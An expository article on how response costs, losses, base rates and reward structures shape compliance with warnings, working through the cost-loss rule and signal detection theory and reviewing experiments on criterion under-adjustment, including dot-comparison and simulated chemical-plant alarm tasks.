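# Response cost and payoff structure in warning compliance experiments

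## How costs and losses decide when an alarm is worth heeding

A warning is a signal that a danger may be present, usually coupled with a recommended response, such as leaving a building or shutting down an engine. People comply with a warning when they take the recommended action. Psychologists, economists and meteorologists have studied compliance in many settings, and some of their experiments assign a payoff to each possible outcome. Participants give up money, points, time or effort each time they respond, and they lose more when they ignore a warning that proves true. Since the experimenter knows the payoffs and often the odds, they can work out which responses would have served participants best and compare those with what participants did. The results bear on whether people and governments will do too little about warnings of danger from AI when the recommended response, such as regulation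 or a pause in development, is expensive.

Whether an alarm is worth heeding depends mostly on the response cost and the loss. The response cost is what a person gives up by following the warning, whether or not the danger is real. The loss is what that person suffers if the danger is real and nobody acts.

### The cost-loss rule

A danger is either present or absent, and a person either responds or does not, which makes four possible outcomes. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, a review of yes-or-no diagnosis in fields from cancer screening to aircraft inspection, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) call a response to a real danger a true positive and a response to no danger a false positive. Doing nothing about a real danger is a false negative, and doing nothing when there is no danger is a true negative. If C is the response cost and L is the loss, both kinds of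 positive cost C, because responding costs the same whether or not the danger is real. A false negative costs L, and a true negative costs nothing.

Choosing between responding and not responding then means comparing averages. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, define the expected value of an option as the sum of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Heeding the warning costs C for certain. Ignoring it costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so pL on average. Heeding is cheaper whenever C is less than pL, which is the same as

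p > C/L.

The right-hand side is the cost-loss ratio. If responding costs a tenth of the loss, it pays at any probability of danger above 10%.

The derivation assumes that responding prevents the whole loss, but many real responses prevent only part of it. If the response prevents a fraction e of the loss, the threshold rises to C/(eL). For example, the threshold probability doubles when the response prevents half the loss.

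Suppose heeding an alarm costs 10, ignoring a true alarm costs 100, and 20% of alarms are true. Heeding every alarm then costs 10 per alarm, while ignoring every alarm costs an average of 20. Someone might instead respond to a fifth of the alarms because a fifth are true. Without knowing which ones are true, this person pays 10 on 20% of all alarms and an average of 20 on the other 80%, for an overall average of 18 per alarm (2 + 16).

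| Policy | Average cost per alarm if heeding costs 10 | Average cost per alarm if heeding costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Heed every alarm | 10 | 30 |
| Heed 20% of alarms, chosen at random | 18 | 22 |
| Ignore every alarm | 20 | 20 |

When heeding costs 10, the cheapest policy is to heed every alarm, although four in five are false. When heeding costs 30, the cheapest policy is to ignore every alarm, because the cost-loss ratio of 0.3 exceeds the 20% chance of danger.

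In alarm tasks, experimenters have observed both extreme responding, where people respond to nearly all alarms or nearly none, and probability matching, where they respond to about the same share of alarms as are true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) point out in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that reasoning from expected values leads to extreme responding. The average cost of heeding a random share q of alarms is qC + (1 − q)pL, which is linear in q and therefore lowest at q = 0 or q = 1. Matching can therefore never beat the better extreme. It does beat the worse one, as both columns of the table show, so extreme responding is evidence of good judgement only if participants chose the better extreme.

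Matching may appeal to people partly because it resembles what someone who could identify the true alarms would do. That person would also heed 20% of alarms, but would pay only 2 per alarm. Checking whether an alarm is true before acting is therefore worth at most 8 per alarm, the difference between 2 and 10. Manzey and colleagues call anything that allows this check "alarm validity information". When it is available, a person can comply, ignore the alarm, or check first, and the table does not cover the last option.

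### Why alarms about rare dangers are mostly false

The p in the rule is the probability of danger once the alarm has sounded. For a series of alarms, it equals the share that are true, which is the number of hits divided by the total of hits and false alarms. Researchers call this the positive predictive value, or PPV. Designers can raise the PPV by building a better detector, but Manzey and colleagues stress that it also depends on how common the danger is (the base rate), and that a good detector can have a very low PPV if the danger is rare.

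Suppose an alarm sounds on 95% of dangerous occasions and 5% of safe ones. If danger is present half the time, 95% of its alarms are true. If danger is present only 1% of the time, then 100 of every 10,000 occasions are dangerous, and the alarm sounds on 95 of those and on 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. The share of alarms that are true (the PPV) is then 95 out of 590, or 16%. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the same alarm has a PPV below 2%. A person with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 should therefore heed the alarm at a base rate of 1% and ignore it at one in a thousand.

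The same terms help to distinguish compliance from reliance. Compliance is doing what an alarm recommends when it sounds, and its payoff depends on the PPV. Reliance is not acting while the alarm is silent, and its payoff depends on how often silence means safety. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) proposed compliance and reliance as two dimensions of trust in a warning system. Most experiments that vary response cost concern compliance.

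Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the cost-loss rule to Aesop's fable, in which villagers run to help a shepherd boy two or three times, find no wolf, and stay at home when the wolf comes. They put the cost of responding at $60 (an hour's work for six villagers at $10 each) and the loss at $600 (three sheep at $200 each), which gives a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. On these figures, the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, and the villagers should keep responding even if up to 90% of his alarms are false, but they gave up when about 67% were false.

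The prices are rough, but the conclusion does not depend heavily on them. If the wolf took only one sheep, the ratio would be 0.3, and an alarm with a one-in-three chance of being true would still be just worth heeding. A more serious objection is that the calculation assumes the boy's warnings reflect honest and accurate probabilities. Villagers who have run up the hill three times and never seen a wolf do not know that, and have to estimate the PPV from a record that contains no true alarms. Their refusal could come from a low estimate of p as easily as from a failure to weigh costs against losses. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by telling participants the PPV or by asking them what they believe it is.

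Roulston and Smith use the fable to distinguish a prescriptive model of how people should respond from a descriptive model of how they do. They then ask what a forecaster should do if people comply less as false alarms become more common. In their simplest version, the forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the compliance rate equals the lowest probability at which the forecaster issues a warning. If the forecaster warns at 30%, for example, 30% of people comply. When responding costs almost nothing relative to the loss, the best threshold for warning is about 58%, whereas the plain cost-loss rule would put it close to zero. The British weather service used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather at the time. This agreement is suggestive at most, because Roulston and Smith chose the link between threshold and compliance for simplicity and had no measurements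 to support it.

The phrase "false alarm rate" is easy to misread in this literature because it has two meanings. Roulston and Smith use it for the share of warnings that no event follows, which is 1 minus the PPV. In signal detection theory, it means the share of safe occasions on which the alarm sounds. For the detector described above, at a base rate of 1%, the first figure is 84% and the second is 5%.

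### When the evidence comes in degrees

The alarms discussed so far either sound or stay silent. In many experiments, participants instead get evidence of varying strength, such as a faint tone or a blurred image, and decide how much is enough to act on. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals and psychologists later adopted, extends the cost-loss rule to this case.

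Swets and colleagues illustrate the choice of a cutoff with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise the pressure in the eye. In their stylised example, normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. The two distributions overlap between 10 and 40, where a reading could come from either group. Whoever makes the diagnosis has to pick a cutoff, called the criterion, and treat every reading above it, say 30, as disease. A lower, more lenient criterion catches more disease but raises more false alarms, and a higher, stricter one does the reverse. In another of their examples, a radiologist who acts when the probability of breast cancer is at least 5% detects 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. With the same skill but a 2% threshold, the radiologist detects 95 and wrongly flags 50.

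To say where the criterion should go, the theory describes each piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio: how probable that evidence is if the danger is present, divided by how probable it is if the danger is absent. At a pressure of 30 in the glaucoma example the curve for diseased eyes is about twice as high as the curve for normal eyes, so the likelihood ratio is about 2. The best policy is to respond whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a value β, where

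β = (probability of no danger ÷ probability of danger) × (payoff difference if no danger ÷ payoff difference if danger).

The probabilities are those before the evidence comes in. Each payoff difference is the payoff for the right answer minus the payoff for the wrong one. Swets and colleagues give two examples. If danger and safety are equally likely and being right about danger matters twice as much as being right about safety, β is 1/2, a lenient criterion. If the payoff differences are equal and danger is present a third of the time, β is 2.

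The cost-loss rule is a special case of this formula. When there is no danger, the right answer costs nothing and the wrong one costs C, a difference of C. When there is danger, the right answer costs C and the wrong one costs L, a difference of L − C. With b for the base rate,

β = ((1 − b)/b) × (C/(L − C)).

By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after seeing the evidence are b/(1 − b) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. When the likelihood ratio equals β, those odds are C/(L − C), which is a probability of C/L. Responding when the likelihood ratio exceeds β is therefore the same policy as responding when the probability of danger exceeds the cost-loss ratio.

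How far the criterion has to move in order to reach β depends on how well the evidence separates the two cases. The standard model assumes two bell curves of equal width. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, define sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", as the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. Put the zero of the scale midway between the centres. This is the neutral point, where the likelihood ratio is 1. With curves of this shape the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows in proportion to distance from the neutral point, at a rate of d′ per standard deviation, so

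optimal criterion = ln β ÷ d′.

In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed participants two squares of dots for 300 milliseconds and asked which held more. On some trials a correct answer for one side earned 3 points and a correct answer for the other earned 1. Errors earned nothing, and both sides were equally likely to be right. The probabilities therefore cancel in the formula, so β is 3 and its natural logarithm is 1.10. For a participant with a d′ of 1.5, the optimal criterion is 1.10 ÷ 1.5 = 0.73 standard deviations from the neutral point, on the side of the 1-point answer. This participant should give the 1-point answer only when the evidence for it is fairly strong.

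Moving the criterion from the neutral point to the optimum of 0.73 raises earnings but causes more mistakes. At the neutral point, the participant gets 77% of trials right and earns an average of 1.55 points per trial. At 0.73, accuracy drops to 72% because the participant now gets nearly half of the low-paying cases wrong, but average earnings rise to 1.65. Moving only half that distance earns 1.63, so an experimenter who looked only at earnings could easily miss that the participant's criterion was well short of the optimum.

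The required shift shrinks as the evidence gets clearer. With the same 3:1 rewards, it is 1.10 at a d′ of 1 and 0.37 at a d′ of 3. Locke and Robinson work through a task in which participants tell a high tone from a low one, with a d′ of about 3.5 and four times the reward for the high tone. The optimal criterion there is only 0.4 from neutral. Two groups with identical payoffs can therefore both be right to place their criteria differently if their d′ differs.

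### What "conservative" means here

In the literature on criterion placement, conservatism means moving the criterion in the direction the payoffs favour, but not far enough. Locke and Robinson define it as placing the criterion somewhere between the neutral point and the optimum. "Under-adjustment" is a clearer name, because "conservative" usually means cautious, while a conservative criterion in this sense can be reckless or overcautious depending on the payoffs.

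Suppose danger is present on half of all occasions, the loss is 100 and d′ is 1.5. The table compares the best policy with one that moves the criterion only half as far. Negative criterion values are lenient and positive ones are strict.

| Response cost | Optimal criterion | Share of occasions acted on at the optimum | Share acted on after half the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.46 | 87% | 71% |
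| 90 | +1.46 | 13% | 29% |

When the response cost is 10, the loss is much larger than the cost, so the best policy is to act on weak evidence. A person who under-adjusts will under-respond, acting on fewer warnings than would minimise expected costs. When the response cost is 90, the best policy is to wait for strong evidence. The same under-adjustment then leads the person to over-respond, acting more than twice as often as the costs justify.

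The effect of under-adjustment also depends on the base rate. By the formula for β, the optimal criterion is neutral when the base rate equals the cost-loss ratio. If the danger is more common than that, people who under-adjust respond too little, and if it is rarer, they respond too much. When a danger is rare but the loss is enormous, the rarity raises the optimal criterion and the loss lowers it, so a person who under-adjusts equally for both may end up close to the optimum. But people may not adjust equally for both, since Zheng and colleagues measured smaller shifts for rewards than for probabilities. Someone who allowed fully for the rarity of a danger but only half for the size of the loss would respond too little.

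### Whether cost lowers compliance, and whether it lowers it too far

The claim that compliance falls as response cost rises is different from the claim that compliance is lower than the cost justifies. Anyone who follows the cost-loss rule will comply less often as the cost rises, because a higher C raises the threshold that p must exceed. Finding this drop in an experiment shows that participants noticed the cost, not that they made a mistake.

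Suppose a group faces the alarm from the first example, with 20% of alarms true and a loss of 100. The group heeds 90% of alarms when heeding costs 10 and 60% when it costs 30. The cheapest policy is to heed every alarm at the low cost and none at the high one, so the group responds slightly too little at the low cost and far too much at the high one. Because compliance falls by a third, though, a report of the study might well say that cost deterred people from heeding warnings. The under-adjusting person in the last table also acts too rarely at the low cost (71% of occasions) and too often at the high one (29%).

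Answering the second question takes more information: the probability of danger, the response cost, the loss, and how much of the loss the response prevents. Researchers can fix all four in a laboratory but usually not in studies of real warnings, which often measure only how compliance changes with cost.

Average compliance rates can also mislead. Roulston and Smith note that a compliance rate can mean either the chance that any one person responds or the fraction of people who do. If 60% of a group heeds every alarm and 40% heeds none, the average makes people look indecisive, even though each may be following the cost-loss rule exactly with a different response cost. Someone who would lose a day's wages by evacuating has a higher threshold than someone who would not.

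These calculations define "best" by the payoffs that the experimenter set, but participants may value the outcomes differently. Locke and Robinson note that the subjective value of a reward is commonly found to grow more slowly than its size. If it grows with the square root, a 3:1 reward feels like 1.73:1, and the best criterion for that person at a d′ of 1.5 is 0.37, half as far from neutral as the criterion that maximizes points. They also suggest that some participants care about being right as well as about being paid. In the dot task, a participant with that preference who stayed at the neutral point would earn a tenth of a point less per trial but get 77% of the answers right instead of 72%.

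## Detection tasks that pay more for one answer than the other

In a detection task with unequal rewards, the experimenter sets the odds and the payoffs, and can calculate each participant's d′ from their right and wrong answers. The optimal criterion depends only on these three quantities, so these tasks give the cleanest measurements of how far people adapt to payoffs. Someone who earns 3 points for one answer and 1 for the other faces the same problem as someone deciding whether a faint sign of trouble justifies acting, although the tasks look nothing like warnings. Zheng and colleagues' participants, for example, compared dots and never saw an alarm.

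### How far people move

Zheng and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and design, then recruited 319 people online. One square held 100 dots and the other 85. Some cues showed the 3:1 rewards described earlier. Others indicated that one side was three times as likely to hold more dots, and with these cues every correct answer earned 1 point. β is 3 in both cases, so at a given d′, participants trying to maximize their points should have shifted their criteria equally far for both kinds of cue. The cue came before the dots in some conditions and after them in others.

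The table gives median distances from the neutral point in standard deviations, with cues favouring the left side listed before cues favouring the right.

| Cue | Actual criterion | Optimal criterion | Share of the required shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, before the dots | 0.19, 0.23 | 0.69, 0.67 | 28%, 34% |
| Reward, after the dots | 0.30, 0.23 | 0.73, 0.74 | 41%, 31% |
| Probability, before the dots | 0.58, 0.55 | 0.76, 0.79 | 76%, 70% |
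| Probability, after the dots | 0.75, 0.67 | 0.95, 0.91 | 79%, 74% |

The typical participant shifted the criterion about a third of the optimal distance when rewards were unequal and about three quarters when probabilities were unequal. With a d′ of 1.5, the resulting criterion of 0.23 for unequal rewards would be optimal if the 3-point answer were worth only 1.4 times as much as the other. Participants using that criterion would earn about 1.60 points per trial, only slightly less than the maximum of 1.65.

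Whether the cue came before or after the dots made no reliable difference. When participants learned the rewards only after the dots had vanished, the rewards could not have affected how they looked at the dots, so the shortfall in those conditions must have arisen when they chose an answer.

Another condition suggests that participants could apply a stricter standard. They saw no cue and rated each answer as either less or more than 75% likely to be right. Answering "right" with high confidence takes the same strength of evidence as answering "right" when "left" is worth three times as many points. Participants set their confidence criteria 0.73 and 0.82 standard deviations from neutral on the two sides, roughly where the best criterion for rewards lay. Zheng and colleagues count these criteria as under-adjusted too, because the d′ they measured in this condition was low, which puts the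 optimum at about 2. Still, participants required far more evidence to report high confidence than to turn down a 3-point answer.

One limit of the design is that participants lost nothing for errors and got no feedback after each trial, so they could not see how much reward they missed by placing a criterion poorly. The probability cues were also less accurate than participants were told. They should have been right on 75% of trials, since the cued side was described as three times as likely, but they were right on only 66%. At the true odds, the optimal criteria would have been about 0.46 to 0.57, and the participants' criteria of 0.55 to 0.75 would count as slightly over-adjusted. Participants had little chance of discovering the cues' true accuracy, and their criteria were the same in both halves of the experiment, so it seems fair to judge them by the odds they were told. This choice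 affects the figure of three quarters for probability cues but not the figure of a third for rewards.

The exclusions may also matter. Participants saw each cue on only 50 trials per condition, and d′ and the criterion cannot be computed for someone who got every trial of one kind right or every one wrong. Zheng and colleagues left such values out, so each comparison in the table includes only 169 to 194 people, although 257 to 301 passed the quality checks in each condition. Participants who chose the 3-point side almost every time were especially likely to be excluded. When Zheng and colleagues used a standard correction to keep these participants in, the pattern of shifts looked much the same, so the exclusions probably did not create the shortfall, though they may have enlarged it.

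### Whether other tasks agree

Locke and Robinson found a shortfall of the same size when they reanalysed data from Aylward and colleagues' tone task with 4:1 rewards. The optimal criterion was 0.4 standard deviations from neutral towards the high-tone answer. Participants without anxiety or low mood moved 0.13 in that direction, a third of the way, while those with such symptoms ended up 0.05 on the wrong side of neutral. These estimates are rough, however, because the task was easy and a criterion is hard to locate precisely when participants make few errors.

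Healy and Kubovy (1981) showed people five-digit numbers that stood for heights and asked whether each belonged to a man or a woman. Participants' criteria fell between neutral and optimal, and came closer to optimal when the experimenters varied the base rates than when they varied the rewards. In the later dot task, eight people sorted dots by position for 3 cents or 1 cent per correct answer and showed the same difference.

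One small experiment, reported in Ackermann, Pomplun and Landy's *Conservatism in a 2AFC Task*, found the reverse. Six people judged which of two noisy patches contained a faint striped pattern. In some sessions, a correct answer on one side earned 100 points, a correct answer on the other earned between 40 and 250, and errors lost 100. In other sessions, the rewards were equal and the pattern appeared on the right on 41% to 64% of trials, so the optimal β covered almost the same range. Participants adjusted too little in both kinds of session, but came closer to the optimum when the rewards were unequal.

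This result comes from six people and cannot outweigh the dot task's much larger sample, but it is a reason not to assume that the usual ordering always holds. The payoffs here were milder, with β never far above 1.75, and participants lost points for errors. Either difference could matter, and the penalty for errors brings the task closer to real warnings.

### Payoffs and confidence

Zheng and colleagues report that, in several recent experiments, cues about which side was more likely and cues about which side paid more both influenced most participants' confidence. These experiments include *Priors and Payoffs in Confidence Judgments* (2020), by Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues. A cue that one side is more likely should make people more confident in that side, because it is evidence about where the dots are. Payoffs provide no such evidence, so they should not affect confidence.

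This matters when experimenters ask people how likely they thought the danger was to explain why they ignored an alarm. If payoffs affect such estimates, the answers may already reflect the response cost.

### Distorted values of money and probability

People may set their criteria well for the payoffs and odds they perceive, but perceive both in a distorted way. In prospect theory, an account of how people choose between gambles, the value of a reward V is often written as V^α, with α below 1 when value grows more slowly than the reward. A second curve, with its own parameter γ, flattens differences between probabilities. *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards* (Ackermann and Landy, 2015) uses a version of these curves in which a reward ratio of 3 feels like 3^α and odds of 3 to 1 feel like 3^γ. The logarithm turns these powers into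 multipliers, so a person who did everything else right would move the criterion a fraction α of the full distance for rewards and a fraction γ for probabilities.

Ackermann and Landy took 0.65 for α and 0.5 for γ as reasonable starting values, based on a survey of earlier estimates. With those values, people should cover 65% of the distance for rewards and 50% for probabilities. Participants in the dot task instead covered about a third for rewards and about three quarters for probabilities. Diminishing value alone would explain the reward result only if α were about a third, which is hard to believe of people who were adding up hundreds of points over an hour.

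Typical values of α and γ may not fit a particular person, so Ackermann and Landy measured each participant's own. Participants made 400 choices between pairs of lotteries, with probabilities between 10% and 90% and prizes of up to $50, and played one of their chosen lotteries for real money. They also did a visual detection task in which the probability of a target on each side and the reward for finding it there varied. From each person's α and γ, Ackermann and Landy calculated the criterion that would make the best use of that person's distorted values. The actual criteria were not close to these predictions.

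Ackermann and Landy found that a different calculation better predicted where participants put their criteria. It uses the slope of the payoff curve at the neutral criterion, which shows how much a person gains from the first small move away from neutral. The slope predicted better when they computed it from each person's distorted values than from the actual payoffs. They concluded that people move away from neutral according to how much they stand to gain, rather than by finding the best point.

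The slope of expected reward at the neutral criterion can be a poor guide to the optimal criterion. With 3:1 rewards, the optimal criterion is 1.1 at a d′ of 1 and 2.2 at a d′ of 0.5, but the slope is only about 10% steeper in the harder task. People who go by the slope will therefore fall much further short of the optimum when the evidence is poor. Ackermann and Landy dropped six people after the lottery task because the model could not describe their choices, including one who had calculated expected values. The detection results therefore come only from people whose choices were already consistent with prospect theory.

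The two versions of this explanation differ in what they predict for high stakes. If people make the best use of distorted values, multiplying every payoff by a thousand changes nothing, because the ratio between payoffs stays the same. Performance suffers when that ratio is large, because the distortion shrinks it. With an α of 0.65, a loss a thousand times the response cost would feel only 89 times as large. If people go by the slope, they should move further when the stakes are higher, because the slope is steeper.

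### Shortcuts and mistaken beliefs about the evidence

Probability matching would also produce under-adjustment. A participant in the dot task who chose the favoured side on 75% of trials, because it was right 75% of the time, would adjust by roughly half the optimal amount, but participants adjusted more than that. With reward cues, both sides were equally likely to be right, so a matcher would not have adjusted at all, but participants did. Matching may describe some individuals, but it does not fit the typical participant in either condition.

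Kubovy (1977) suggested that people misjudge the shape of the distributions from which the evidence comes. To find the optimal criterion, a person has to know how much more often a given reading occurs when the danger is present than when it is absent, and few people can know this accurately. Overconfidence would have a similar effect. Locke and Robinson point out that people who overestimate their d′ will shift their criterion too little, because the required shift shrinks as the evidence gets clearer. By the formula, someone who believes d′ is 3 when it is 1.5 will shift half as far as they should. People who underestimate their d′ will shift too far.

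People may also use a rule that doesn't involve the distributions. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a "range model" for tasks in which participants say whether they have seen an item before. In this model, participants guess the strongest and weakest feelings of familiarity they are likely to have and put the criterion somewhere between them. An earlier comparison had favoured this model over probability matching.

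Mistaken beliefs about the evidence cannot explain why people adapt less to rewards than to probabilities. Participants need the same likelihood ratio of 3 to override either cue, whatever they believe about the dots, so the same mistake should shorten both shifts equally. Such beliefs could explain at most the quarter of the distance that participants failed to cover even for probabilities.

The shortfall also persists after practice with the evidence. In a simulated diagnosis task, eight people learned to tell two diseases apart from the height of a bar. They began with equal payoffs and moved on to unequal ones only when their accuracy was within 2% of the best possible and their criteria showed no detectable bias. They still adjusted their criteria too little when one diagnosis paid three times as much as the other.

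Higher stakes might give people a reason to check a false belief about the evidence, but would not correct it. Such beliefs could be a worse problem outside the laboratory, where nobody gets hundreds of practice trials with a rare danger. The direction of the error would depend on whether people overrate or underrate their ability to recognise the danger.

### Learning the criterion by trial and error

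People may find a criterion by trial and error rather than calculate it. In Ido Erev's cutoff reinforcement learning model (1998), a person chooses among several possible cutoffs and comes to favour those that have paid well. Locke and Robinson describe related models in which people adjust the criterion little by little and stop when their earnings no longer seem to rise. Anyone who starts near neutral and stops early will adjust the criterion too little.

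People may stop adjusting their criterion before it reaches the optimum because the remaining gain is hard to notice. At a d′ of 1.5, moving from a criterion of 0.23 to the optimum raises average earnings by only 0.05 points per trial, while each trial earns 0, 1 or 3 points. A person comparing the two criteria by experience would need about 6,000 trials with each before the difference in average earnings was twice its standard error.

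Criteria also take time to move. Brown and Steyvers alternated blocks of easy and difficult trials and estimated that participants took around 14 trials on average to adjust to each change. In the dot task, participants moved their criteria most of the way for the probability cues, even though those cues, like the payoff cues for left, right and neither, came in random order. A lag of around 14 trials would have kept their criteria near neutral for both kinds of cue. Participants got no feedback after each trial, so they must have moved their criteria by following the instructions rather than by learning from their earnings.

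Learning therefore cannot be the whole explanation in the dot task, but a lack of learning may explain why participants never improved. Locke and Robinson note that when people also have to learn the odds, their estimates can drift towards 50–50, and that people sometimes rely on recent trials even when the experimenter has told them the odds.

Raising the stakes does not make this kind of learning easier. If every payoff is a hundred times larger, the difference in payoff between two criteria and the noise around it both grow a hundredfold. A person who faces a high-stakes choice only once or twice in a lifetime also has almost no experience to learn from. Shortfalls due to slow learning should therefore persist in such choices unless someone works out the answer in advance.

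### Payoffs that barely punish a poor criterion

The weak signal in earnings is an example of a general problem that von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) analysed for several kinds of task in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*. The payoffs determine which criterion is best, but the curve relating expected earnings to the criterion is nearly flat around its highest point, so participants who use a somewhat different criterion earn almost as much.

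In their simplest example, a participant picks the brighter of two objects and earns a cent for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The best rule is to name an object whenever it is more than 50% likely to be the brighter. If all levels of certainty come up equally often, a participant who uses any threshold between 25% and 75% loses at most about 8% of the maximum earnings, and one who picks a new threshold at random on every trial loses less than 12%. In a standard detection task with equal payoffs, a criterion one standard deviation from the optimum reduces earnings by about 10%. Participants in the dot task missed the reward-maximizing criterion by about half a standard deviation.

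People also have little reason to keep their criterion steady when moving it barely changes their expected payoff. In one of von Winterfeldt and Edwards's calculations, a criterion that varies enough to reduce measured d′ from a true value of 2.0 to 1.4 costs the participant less than a tenth of a cent per trial. Zheng and colleagues found that measured d′ was lower with a cue than without one in almost every comparison, which they attribute to criteria that varied from trial to trial.

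A flat payoff curve does not by itself explain the direction of the error, though. People with no incentive to be exact should miss on both sides of the optimum, but in all of these tasks the typical criterion is too close to neutral. Something else must make people start near neutral or move towards it, and because the curve is flat, they then have little incentive to move away.

Flatness also does not explain the difference between rewards and probabilities in the dot task. At a d′ of 1.5, moving the criterion from neutral to optimal would have gained participants 0.10 points per trial with a reward cue and 0.05 with a probability cue, taking the stated odds at face value. The slope at neutral was also twice as steep for rewards. Participants therefore had more to gain from adapting to rewards than to probabilities, but they adapted to rewards less. This is also evidence against Ackermann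 and Landy's slope rule, at least when people have only instructions to go by.

The better evidence that people miss the optimum because earnings are nearly flat around it comes from varying d′, which measures how easily the two categories can be told apart. Earnings fall most steeply around the optimum when d′ is between about 2 and 3. The eight people who sorted dots by position came closer to the optimum at a d′ of 2.16 than at a d′ of 1, as expected if a steeper drop in earnings corrects people more.

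The choice of criterion affects the expected payoff much more when ignoring a danger costs far more than responding to it. Suppose a danger is present half the time, the response cost is 10, the loss is 100 and d′ is 1.5. The average cost per occasion is 9.4 with the best criterion and 16.3 with a neutral one. Someone who moves only a third of the way from neutral to the best criterion, as people did for rewards in the dot task, has an average cost of 11.8, which is 26% higher than the best achievable. In the dot task, participants gave up about 3% of their possible earnings. An experiment with small rewards and no losses can therefore make under-adjustment look less costly than it would be in a case that resembles a warning.

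Von Winterfeldt and Edwards show that multiplying all the payoffs by the same number leaves these percentages unchanged. It does raise the amount of money at stake, which is why they recommend larger payoffs. One percent of a billion-dollar decision is $10 million, which should be enough to justify checking the criterion.

### The wish to be right

Rewards and probabilities differ most clearly in their relation to accuracy. Favouring the more likely answer earns more points and also produces more correct answers, whereas favouring the better-rewarded answer earns more points but lowers accuracy. People who care about being right as well as about earning will settle on a criterion between the one that maximises accuracy and the one that maximises points. Zheng and colleagues favour this explanation for why the criterion shifts less with rewards than with probabilities.

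Suppose participants get some private satisfaction from each correct answer, worth a points to them, in addition to the points they earn. The ratio of payoffs in the dot task is then (3 + a) to (1 + a). If a is 4, the ratio is 7 to 5, and the best criterion at a d′ of 1.5 is 0.22, close to the one participants used. So the explanation works if being right was worth about 4 points to them, which is more than the larger reward of 3 points but not absurd, given how little a point is worth.

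Feedback can strengthen or weaken this wish. In the diagnosis task, the usual feedback showed how many points the correct answer would have earned, so every error looked like a loss, even one the best policy would also have made. In other sessions, the feedback showed what the best policy had earned on that patient. When the best policy had also been wrong, participants could see that their error was no reason to change their criterion. Their criteria came closer to the optimum with this feedback.

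The improvement was larger at a d′ of 1 than at a d′ of 2.2. Earning the most means giving up about 8 percentage points of accuracy at the lower d′ and about 3 at the higher one. The explanation predicts this difference, because feedback that makes errors easier to accept should help most where the best policy requires the most errors. In models fitted to the data, the weight that participants put on accuracy fell with practice when they saw the best policy's results, and stayed about the same with the usual feedback.

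The wish to be right does not explain all the evidence. It predicts full adjustment to probabilities, but participants in the dot task adjusted only about three quarters of the way. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may trust what they see more than they trust a cue, but call this speculative. The experiment by Ackermann and colleagues is a more direct problem, because rewards moved people closer to the optimum than probabilities did. Still, the wish to be right is the only explanation considered here that predicts the gap found in the larger experiment.

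It also gives the most hopeful forecast for high stakes. For someone who values being right at a fixed 4 points, the best criterion when the rewards rise from 3 and 1 to 300 and 100 is 0.72, almost the same as the 0.73 that maximises earnings. Under-adjustment would persist only if people cared more about being right when more was at stake. That could easily be true of an official who has to explain a costly false alarm in public and whose reputation suffers for any mistake, even one that came from a sensible policy. The tasks described here paid mostly in points or cents, so they cannot show which of these effects is stronger.

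## Alarms in simulated control rooms

People who run chemical plants or fly aircraft usually work on other tasks until an alarm sounds, and responding to it takes time and attention away from those tasks. Experimenters reproduce this situation by paying participants for two or more tasks at once and adding an alarm that is often wrong. Participants only have to decide whether to act on the alarm, whereas in the dot and tone tasks they judged the evidence themselves.

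Manzey and colleagues conducted the most detailed work of this kind, four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. In one task, participants worked out how much of a chemical was missing and ordered it, earning 1.5 points per correct order. Meanwhile, containers of finished product passed a control station about every eight seconds. An automatic detector showed a green light if it classified the product as sound and a red one if it classified it as faulty. Participants had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. They gained 2 points for each correct decision and lost 2 for each wrong one, and their points determined part of their pay.

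All five groups used the same detector, which caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of sound ones. The experimenters varied only how common faults were, from 5% to 81% of containers, which gave the alarm a positive predictive value of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the group.

### Alarms that nobody can check

The 56 students in experiment 1 could not find out whether a particular alarm was true. At a PPV of p, reworking a flagged container earns 2 points with probability p and loses 2 otherwise, an average of 4p − 2. Letting it pass earns an average of 2 − 4p. Rework earns more only when p is above 0.5, so the cost-loss ratio is one half. Clicking on rework also took a little time from the ordering task, which raises the threshold slightly. The best policy was therefore to ignore every alarm at PPVs of 0.1 and 0.3 and to heed every alarm at 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.5,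 both policies earned the same from the alarms, but ignoring them was slightly better because it left more time for ordering.

The table shows what participants did in the second of two blocks of 100 containers. "Nearly all" means at least 90%, and participants between the extremes count as mixed.

| PPV | Ignored nearly all alarms | Mixed | Heeded nearly all alarms | Average share heeded by the mixed group |
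|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 66% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 10 | – |

Of the 35 participants in the three groups with PPVs up to 0.5, 16 ignored nearly all alarms, 16 used a mixed strategy and 3 heeded nearly all alarms. Averaging these different behaviors produced response rates that looked like probability matching.

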